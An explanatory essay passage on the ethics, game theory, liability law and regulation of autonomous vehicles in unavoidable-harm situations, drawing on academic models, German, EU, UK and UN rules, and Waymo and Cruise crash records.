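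The means objection doesn't apply to most of the cases. In Transplant, the surgeon needs the young man's organs, so the plan fails if he escapes. A car that turns into a wall to avoid two pedestrians doesn't need its passenger to die, because the pedestrians are spared even if the passenger survives. The objection does apply to a car that uses someone else's vehicle as a barrier.

Bracanović also argues that the rule would frighten people. He compares it to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Harris, in which a computer picks healthy people by lot and doctors kill them for their organs, saving at least two patients for each donor. This lottery could raise everyone's chance of survival, but the terror it caused would be a reason to reject it. Under a mandatory rule, he says, a person would likewise die only because they were outnumbered on a particular street at a particular moment.

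However, the lottery selects people who were in no danger, while an occupant whose car is about to hit someone is already part of an emergency. People also already put up with road traffic, although it kills at random, and the rule would reduce that risk for most of them. Whether they would still be more afraid is a question for research, and Bracanović says he does not try to answer it.

Bracanović's alternative works best in an emergency, where a car with no such rule could brake in a straight line. It gives no guidance on the billion passes, where a designer who declines to choose between the cyclist and the oncoming driver still determines how many collisions each will have. In the example of the two companies, both companies' cars cause the same number of deaths and differ only in who dies. Bracanović discusses the example as if an ethics setting could remove the last 20 per cent of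 deaths, and asks whether that would be worth the moral damage. Leaving out the setting would not avoid the difference in who dies.

### Two cars and one gap

A rule can also work well for one car but fail when two cars follow it at once. Suppose two AVs are driving side by side in the outer lanes of a three-lane road, with the middle lane empty. A lorry ahead sheds its load, which blocks both outer lanes, and neither car can stop in time. Each car's software calculates that the middle lane is free, so both swerve into it and collide.

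The table gives invented harms for this case, with car A's occupant first.

| | B brakes straight | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| A brakes straight | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0 |
| A swerves | 0, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.6 |

The best result is for one car to swerve into the gap while the other brakes, for a total harm of 0.2. This is the game of chicken again, but unlike a car and a pedestrian, two cars with the same software and the same information will do the same thing. The total will then be 0.4 if both brake or 1.2 if both swerve. Choosing at random helps only slightly. If each car independently swerves one time in six, the best such rule here, the expected total falls from 0.4 to about 0.37.

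The simplest convention, Davnall's, is for every car to brake in a straight line, which guarantees 0.4. Human drivers have long practice with it, but Davnall argues for it only tentatively when several vehicles are involved.

A more ambitious convention could give the gap to the car on the left. This would halve the total harm to 0.2 without the cars exchanging messages. It would fail if the cars disagreed about the situation, for instance because one had not detected the blocked lane. Suppose that in such cases they both brake half the time and both swerve half the time, for an average total harm of 0.8. The convention then causes less harm than straight braking if the cars disagree in fewer than a third of emergencies. Human drivers would also have to know about the convention, or one of them might already be swerving into the middle lane.

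The computer-checked proof for Mobileye's safe-distance rule doesn't help here, because it covers only movement along the road and the danger comes from moving sideways.

**Cars could also coordinate by radio.** The car on the left might swerve only after receiving confirmation that the other would brake, and otherwise brake itself. If a message were lost, the outcome would be no worse than with straight braking, except for the time spent waiting. Airliners' collision-avoidance systems have used a similar method for decades, exchanging signals so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend. The method depends on both crews obeying. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, one crew followed a controller's contrary order, both aircraft descended, and 71 people died in the collision. Cars would also usually have less time to respond than pilots, who tend to have many seconds, and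 they share the road with cyclists who carry no transmitter.

Pickering and colleagues have applied game theory to crashes involving AVs. A rule of this type could fill in the table for the particular emergency and pick the combination with the least total harm. If car A has one occupant and car B has four, B should take the gap, because A then brakes and one person is harmed instead of four. But both cars have to fill in the same table. If A's software has no count of the people in B, it may assign the gap to A, and the cars collide. The cars therefore also have to communicate, and the rule gives selfish owners a reason to have their cars report four occupants when there is only one.

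A table with invented harms can show that such a rule is consistent, but not how often two real cars would calculate the same numbers. The planner tests by Geisslinger and colleagues and by Tolksdorf and colleagues cannot show this either, because they placed a single AV among road users who did not react to it. A useful test would run the same planner in every car, then add cars from a second manufacturer and human drivers, and count how often two vehicles choose the same gap.

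## Who is responsible, and what does the law require?

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco stepped into a crossing against the signal, and a human driver hit her. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but struck her too. Its software misclassified this as a side collision, and the car pulled over, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries, and the human driver left the scene.

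One way to assign responsibility is to ask who could have prevented the injuries. Lawyers call this the but-for test, under which an act is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The pedestrian could have waited, the driver could have stopped for her, and Cruise's engineers could have written software that recognised a person under the car. All three therefore count as causes, but the test doesn't rank them. Waiting would have prevented all the injuries, while better software would have prevented only those from the dragging.

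In other cases the test identifies no one. Suppose a car door opens in front of a cyclist. She could swerve into the next lane if it were clear for ten metres, but an AV is moving into the front half of that space and a van into the back half. If only one of them had held back, the other would still have blocked her, so neither made a difference by itself, even though together they left her no room to swerve.

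### Fault under the rules of the road

Traffic rules narrow down who could be responsible for a crash because people know from them what to expect of one another. For instance, the driver behind must keep a safe distance under both the highway code and Mobileye's formula. But several people can break rules in the same crash, and a court must then compare their faults.

*Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2019) describes two ways of treating an injured person who was also careless. Contributory negligence can bar that person from any compensation, while comparative negligence only reduces it. If a court valued a pedestrian's injuries at $1 million and found her 20 per cent at fault, she would get nothing under contributory negligence and $800,000 under comparative negligence. For about a century, American courts have also let injured people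 sue the manufacturer of a dangerous car, an option that matters more when the car has no driver to sue.

Criminal law fits these cases less well because it usually requires a guilty person. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the car's operator was not watching the road. Di and colleagues report that prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but in a similar crash involving a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, there would be no operator to charge.

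### Counting the options that each party took away

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried to measure causal responsibility directly. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (2023) is based on the idea that people in traffic influence one another by narrowing each other's options. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) extend the measure to groups in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*. They put road users on a grid, where each can stay still or move one to four squares in any of four directions, for a total of 17 possible moves.

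Let n be the number of moves still open to somebody, given what everyone else does. Let n* be the number that would have been open if another party had made the move expected of it. That party's score is

(n* − n) / n*.

Suppose the cyclist would have ten moves if the AV and the van had both stayed back, and four of them need the gap in the next lane. As things are, she has six. If only the AV had stayed back, she would still have six, so the AV's score is (6 − 6)/6 = 0. The van's score is also 0. If both had stayed back, she would have ten, so their score as a group is (10 − 6)/10 = 0.4. The cyclist's score for her own path is the share of moves she has left, 0.6.

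In a simulation by George and colleagues, a robot crossed the path of seven pedestrians and hit four of them. By the individual measure, the robot had narrowed the options of only three pedestrians, but the group measure showed that it had narrowed those of the other four jointly with another pedestrian. The method also ranks anyone who narrows a person's options, alone or as part of a group like the AV and the van, as more influential than someone whose move matters only because of what others have already blocked. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) adapts the individual measure from grids to continuous movement, so that engineers can use it to guide a car's decisions as well as to judge past ones.

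The scores depend heavily on which move counts as expected. George and colleagues assume that everyone is expected to stay still, so a car that drives through a green light would get a positive score for restricting people at the kerb. If the expected move were to drive on at green, the same car would score zero. Traffic rules therefore have to define the expected move.

The measure can also miss the worst part of a crash. Once the woman in San Francisco was trapped under the robotaxi, she had no options left to lose, so the dragging would score zero. Counting lost options can help an investigator work out who shaped a situation, but it doesn't measure how much harm each party did or show whether anyone was to blame.

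### Rule-following cars among rule-bending drivers

People and AVs may also mispredict each other's moves. *Automated Cars Meet Human Drivers* (Nyholm and Smids, 2020) treats this as a problem of human-robot coordination. AVs strictly follow traffic rules, while people often settle for good-enough driving and bend the rules when it suits them. A driver who expects the AV in front to go through an amber light may hit it when it stops. The driver behind is legally at fault, but the manufacturer knew that such drivers were on the road.

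One remedy is to make AVs drive more like people. Nyholm and Smids are wary of this because some human habits are not worth copying, and copying one such as speeding would require a company to program its cars to break the law. They suggest also considering ways to make people drive more like AVs, using devices such as speed limiters and alcohol locks. They argue that if AVs become much safer than human drivers, people who still want to drive may have a duty to accept such precautions.

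This places the burden on whoever creates more danger on the road, which seems fair between two drivers but offers little to the people most exposed. Devices such as speed limiters can't control how a child on the pavement moves, so the AV has to do nearly all the adapting in encounters with pedestrians.

### Who takes more care when the law changes?

A liability rule affects behaviour before a crash as well as who pays afterwards. Di and colleagues model this as a game with three levels. A lawmaker sets the rule, a single AV manufacturer then decides how good its sensors should be, and human drivers decide how carefully to drive. When an AV and a human driver crash, the manufacturer's share of the loss is

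s = (σ_A / c_A) / (σ_A / c_A + σ_H / c_H).

Here c_A and c_H are the care the AV and the driver take, and σ_A and σ_H are the standards of care the law sets for them. If the standards are equal and the AV takes twice as much care as the driver, the manufacturer pays a third. If the lawmaker doubles the AV's standard, the manufacturer pays half.

Di and colleagues first held both sides to the same standard and increased the proportion of AVs on the road. Until AVs made up about 70 per cent of vehicles, the manufacturer kept improving its sensors, and human drivers responded by taking less care. They were also less careful around AVs than around each other. This is moral hazard, in which people take less care because something else protects them. Crashes still became rarer overall. But in a version where the manufacturer cared much more about sensor costs, AVs were less careful than human drivers,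 and safety got worse as AVs spread, until they made up about 40 per cent of traffic.

In the model, the rule that minimizes the total of crash losses and the cost of taking care is stricter with human drivers while they are the majority and stricter with AVs after that. When the proportion of AVs is low, this rule leads to slightly more crashes than treating both sides alike.

In another version, fear of crashes limited how many AVs the public accepted. AVs made up 36 per cent of traffic under a rule that was very strict with them, and 28 per cent under one that was very strict with human drivers. The rule that was strict with AVs also produced the fewest crashes. Heavy liability need not keep AVs off the road, because it makes them safer, so people trust them more.

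The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. Di and colleagues chose the cost functions partly so that the game would have a single solution. They also tried to match the model to real crash rates, but they give the human rate as 0.08, when 69 crashes in 8,295 recorded incidents is about 0.008. The corrected rate is roughly three times the rate they calculate for Waymo, rather than thirty. The model also assumes that drivers always know when they are facing an AV.

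Its biggest limitation here is that it considers only vehicles. Cyclists already have strong reasons to be careful around cars, and compensation cannot undo a permanent injury. Liability assigns the financial cost of a crash only after the planner has distributed the risk of injury.

### German and European texts on unavoidable harm

Official texts address that earlier decision more directly. In 2017 a German government ethics commission published 20 rules for automated driving. In unavoidable accidents, the rules prohibit "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". They also forbid offsetting victims against one another, but accept that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Under the rules, people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who do not. The commission thought nobody could program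 a choice between one life and another in a way that was beyond ethical doubt. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that the commission also argued for "balancing risks".

The commission's rules are only advice, but a German law in force since July 2021 made part of them binding. The law allows driverless vehicles in approved areas under remote human supervision. The vehicles must be able to avoid and reduce harm, and must put human life above property and other interests. If a car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. A car may hit an empty parked car to spare a pedestrian, but it may not spare a child over an old man because of age. The provision does not specify whether five people count for more than one, or how to treat a passenger compared with a cyclist.

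An expert group for the European Commission published 20 recommendations in 2020. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, the group treats dilemmas as "a limit case of risk management", so a car should apply the same principles in an emergency that it uses to divide risk the rest of the time. The group also recommends redressing inequalities in vulnerability, which might mean that cars have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as other road users.

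That is the closest any of these texts comes to an answer for the cyclist and the passenger. It is not binding, and "the same protection" has at least two meanings. It could mean an equal chance of collision, or an equal risk once the harm from a collision is also counted. If a collision would harm the cyclist five times as much as the passenger, an equal chance of collision would give her five times the risk. Her chance of a collision would have to be a fifth of the passenger's for their risks to be equal.

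The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), still in force, sets binding European rules for type approval, the official check that a vehicle model must pass before sale. The regulation covers fully automated vehicles in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. The manufacturer must show that the system is free of unreasonable risk, which the regulation defines by "the overall level of risk for the vehicle occupants and other road users". That level may not be higher than with a human driver in comparable conditions.

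The technical annex, as adopted in 2022, also bans weighing lives by personal characteristics when harm is unavoidable, and says a car must not rank the lives of people outside it below the lives of those inside. A planner that always put its passengers first would break this second rule, but one that counted everybody equally or gave cyclists double weight would satisfy it.

EU law still keeps the number of driverless vehicles small. The European Commission's scheme allows at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year, according to its amendment of March 2026 (European Commission, 2026). The amendment lifts such limits for automated valet parking, where speeds are low and there are few vulnerable road users, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

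### The British safety principles

Great Britain has a broader law, the Automated Vehicles Act, passed on 20 May 2024. It requires safety principles aimed at making AVs at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer overall. The UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) set out ten draft principles in June. The consultation on them closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

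Under the sixth draft principle, a car should seek to minimise risk to its occupants and others, "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under the seventh, it should be considerate around people at greater risk, including children, cyclists and disabled people. The government rejected a numerical safety target, partly because small early fleets could not produce enough data to test one.

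The Act also requires a company to take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives, and it generally protects a person in the driving seat from prosecution for what the car does while it drives itself. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates the victim and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault. An injured cyclist therefore doesn't have to prove that the software was defective before getting paid.

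The table gives invented figures for human-driven cars and three AV designs, in serious injuries per billion kilometres. The figures illustrate how much these wordings leave undecided.

| | Human-driven cars | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 60 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 40 | 60 | 38 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 48 | 48 |

Design A meets the European definition because it lowers the overall risk, even though pedestrians and cyclists suffer 50 per cent more injuries. The European ban on subordinating people outside the car might not prohibit the design, since the ban concerns emergencies and the extra injuries could come from the car's ordinary lane position. The British draft looks stricter, because it is hard to call a 50 per cent increase in one group's injuries proportionate when another group's fall by more than 80 per cent.

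Designs B and C each prevent 52 injuries and increase nobody's risk. With design B, 50 of the prevented injuries would have happened to people in vehicles and 2 to people outside them. With design C, the split is 30 to 22. Neither the British draft's rule about increases in risk nor the European definition favours one design over the other. The ban on weighing people by age or sex doesn't either, because none of the designs does so. A developer could therefore comply with all these rules and still decide alone which group gets most of the benefit.

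### The United Nations, China and the United States

In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum adopted identical rules under two treaties. Under the older treaty, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the older treaty's version, draft Regulation No. 185, on 30 July. It counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it was not yet in force in December 2026.

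The general standard is again a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the draft requires the system to avoid causing collisions and to reduce the severity of those it cannot avoid. The requirement to reduce severity is clear when only one person is in danger, but when a manoeuvre would make one person's injury milder and another's worse, somebody still has to decide how to compare the two injuries.

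The rules rely more on a company's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use and its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough) than on pass-or-fail tests. This emphasis appears in the meeting reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An authority could therefore ask for the safety case to break down risk by type of road user. But if each authority asks for something different, the same car may be approved on very different evidence.

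China is not a party to the older treaty. Its representative told the forum that a national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. The city of Shenzhen has had its own liability rules since 2022. When a driverless car is at fault in a crash, its owner or manager pays the victim and may then recover the money from the manufacturer.

The United States has no binding federal standard for how an AV must drive. In its *Notice and Request for Comment*, the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, asked for comments on the UN draft, including how it might relate to American rules. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that in July the agency said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards. Tsipursky wants them to cover unusual situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Until such standards exist, much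 of the American law on who pays after a crash comes from the states, which differ in how they treat an injured person's own fault.

### What the industry says its cars do

Public statements from people in the industry mostly deny that a car will have to choose whom to harm. Andrew Chatham's answer in 2016 was to brake. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (August 2026) reported that David Twohig, an engineer who has worked for Waymo, calls the trolley problem for cars a myth. On this view, an AV would in theory never get into a situation where it could not prevent an accident.

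That is wrong as a general claim. The Waymo car in Miami Beach was standing still when a human driver knocked a cyclist's bicycle into it, and no software can stop a tailgating truck from hitting the car ahead. The more careful claim that a good AV seldom creates an emergency itself may well be true, but a regulator cannot infer from it what the car will do in an emergency that someone else causes.

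Mercedes-Benz appeared to give a direct answer in 2016, when one of its safety managers told a magazine that if a car could certainly save one person, it should save the one inside. After public criticism, the company said that the magazine had misquoted him and that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh human lives. Neither statement covers routine driving decisions, such as how much room to leave when passing a cyclist.

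### The record of a large fleet

Waymo publishes far more about results than about priorities. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) gives the company's figures for more than 220 million miles. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 94 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse, 93 per cent fewer pedestrian injuries and 84 per cent fewer cyclist crashes. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which Tsipursky cites, found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes. This category includes much milder crashes, so the two results are compatible.

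These large benefits reach people outside the car. Waymo's fleet would look nothing like design A on these figures. Cyclists seem to have gained less than pedestrians, since Waymo's crash rate is 16 per cent of the human rate for cyclists and 7 per cent for pedestrians. This could be because of how the cars pass cyclists, how cyclists behave around them, or how Waymo counts the two kinds of crash. The percentages also don't show whether a different planner would have protected cyclists better with only a little more risk to passengers.

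Crash counts leave out danger that autonomous cars shift onto other road users. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treated the dark junctions as four-way stops and sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, but requests arrived faster than the staff could answer. Several cars blocked junctions while human drivers cut around them. None of the cars crashed and nobody was hurt, so the injury figures do not include the episode. George and colleagues' measure would not count it either, because they treat staying still as expected behaviour.

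### Collisions in 2026

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph before hitting the child, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been driving carefully enough near a school at drop-off time.

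Waymo compared how quickly the car and a person would brake, while the investigators are asking about the seconds before braking. If the car had been traveling at √(17² − 6²), or about 16 miles per hour, instead of 17, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped it before it reached the child. The driver of the SUV, the child and the designers of the car's approach speed could each have prevented the collision. Waymo's figures are not enough to determine whether the software had allowed for a child behind the SUV, or how much delay to the passenger it would have accepted to guard against one.

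In London on 27 June, a Waymo car turning out of a queue of traffic hit an oncoming motorcyclist, who was able to walk afterwards. O'Malley (2026), in a newsletter essay defending robotaxis in Britain, reports that an employee was driving and had switched the software off while the car was waiting in traffic. Many people online treated a photograph of the scene as proof that AVs are dangerous. Waymo said it was cooperating with the authorities, but its statement did not explain why the employee took over or whether the software would have waited for the motorcycle.

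Similarly, the Miami Beach report doesn't show whether the other driver turned because the Waymo car had stopped and left room, so the stationary car may not have been as uninvolved as it seems.

An investigator trying to find out who bore the risk in any of these cases would need the car's estimates from the seconds before the crash: what it predicted each person would do, which trajectories it evaluated, and how much risk each trajectory posed to each person. The British Act lets regulators demand data and sets up independent investigations, so they could ask for these estimates even when a car stopped in time and nobody was hurt.
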